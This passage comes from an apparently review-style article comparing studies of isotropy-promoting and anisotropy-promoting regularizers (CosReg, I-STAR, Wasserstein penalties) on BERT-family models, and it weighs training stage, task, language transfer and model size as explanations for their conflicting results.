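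In the same experiments, CosReg lowered scores in 20 of the 27 combinations, and the average score over all 27 fell by 0.7 points. The largest drop was in ALBERT's accuracy on the inference task RTE, from 71.3% to 66.0%.

### Possible reasons for the conflict

The results disagree partly because the studies use different measures of anisotropy, and CosReg and I-STAR change different properties. But even the same penalty has different effects in different experiments. Applying CosReg to the last layer lowered English scores in Rudman and Eickhoff's experiments, raised XLM-R's average score on PAWS-X, and made almost no difference to Meyer and Buys's models.

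The stage of training may matter too. Rudman and Eickhoff note that fine-tuning forces a model to change its representations quickly, and they suggest testing I-STAR in pretraining. Meyer and Buys tried a version of this idea in pilot runs and found that a negative weight brought no benefit in continued pretraining, unlike in fine-tuning. However, Ji and colleagues also fine-tuned their models and found that more isotropy helped, so the training stage cannot be the whole explanation.

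The task explains more of the conflict. Classification into a few groups benefits when variance is concentrated in the directions that separate them, which fits Rudman and Eickhoff's results. They also tested their models in the language the models were trained on. A model that transfers from English to Japanese has to use directions that are informative in both languages, and these may differ from the ones that best separate the English examples. Spreading variance more evenly could preserve the shared directions. The main support for this explanation is Ji and colleagues' test of the Wasserstein penalty alone, which covers one model and one task.

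*A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022) used contrastive training to make token representations more isotropic, and reports better generated text on three benchmarks in two languages. But that result combines the training with a new method for choosing the next word, so it doesn't show how much isotropy contributed.

Model size explains the least about why the gains differ. The gains that Meyer and Buys found do not rise steadily with size, and their smaller models mostly scored too close to chance to show any gain. Ji and colleagues' full method raised the PAWS-X average by 1.8 points in multilingual BERT and by 2.0 in the much larger XLM-R.
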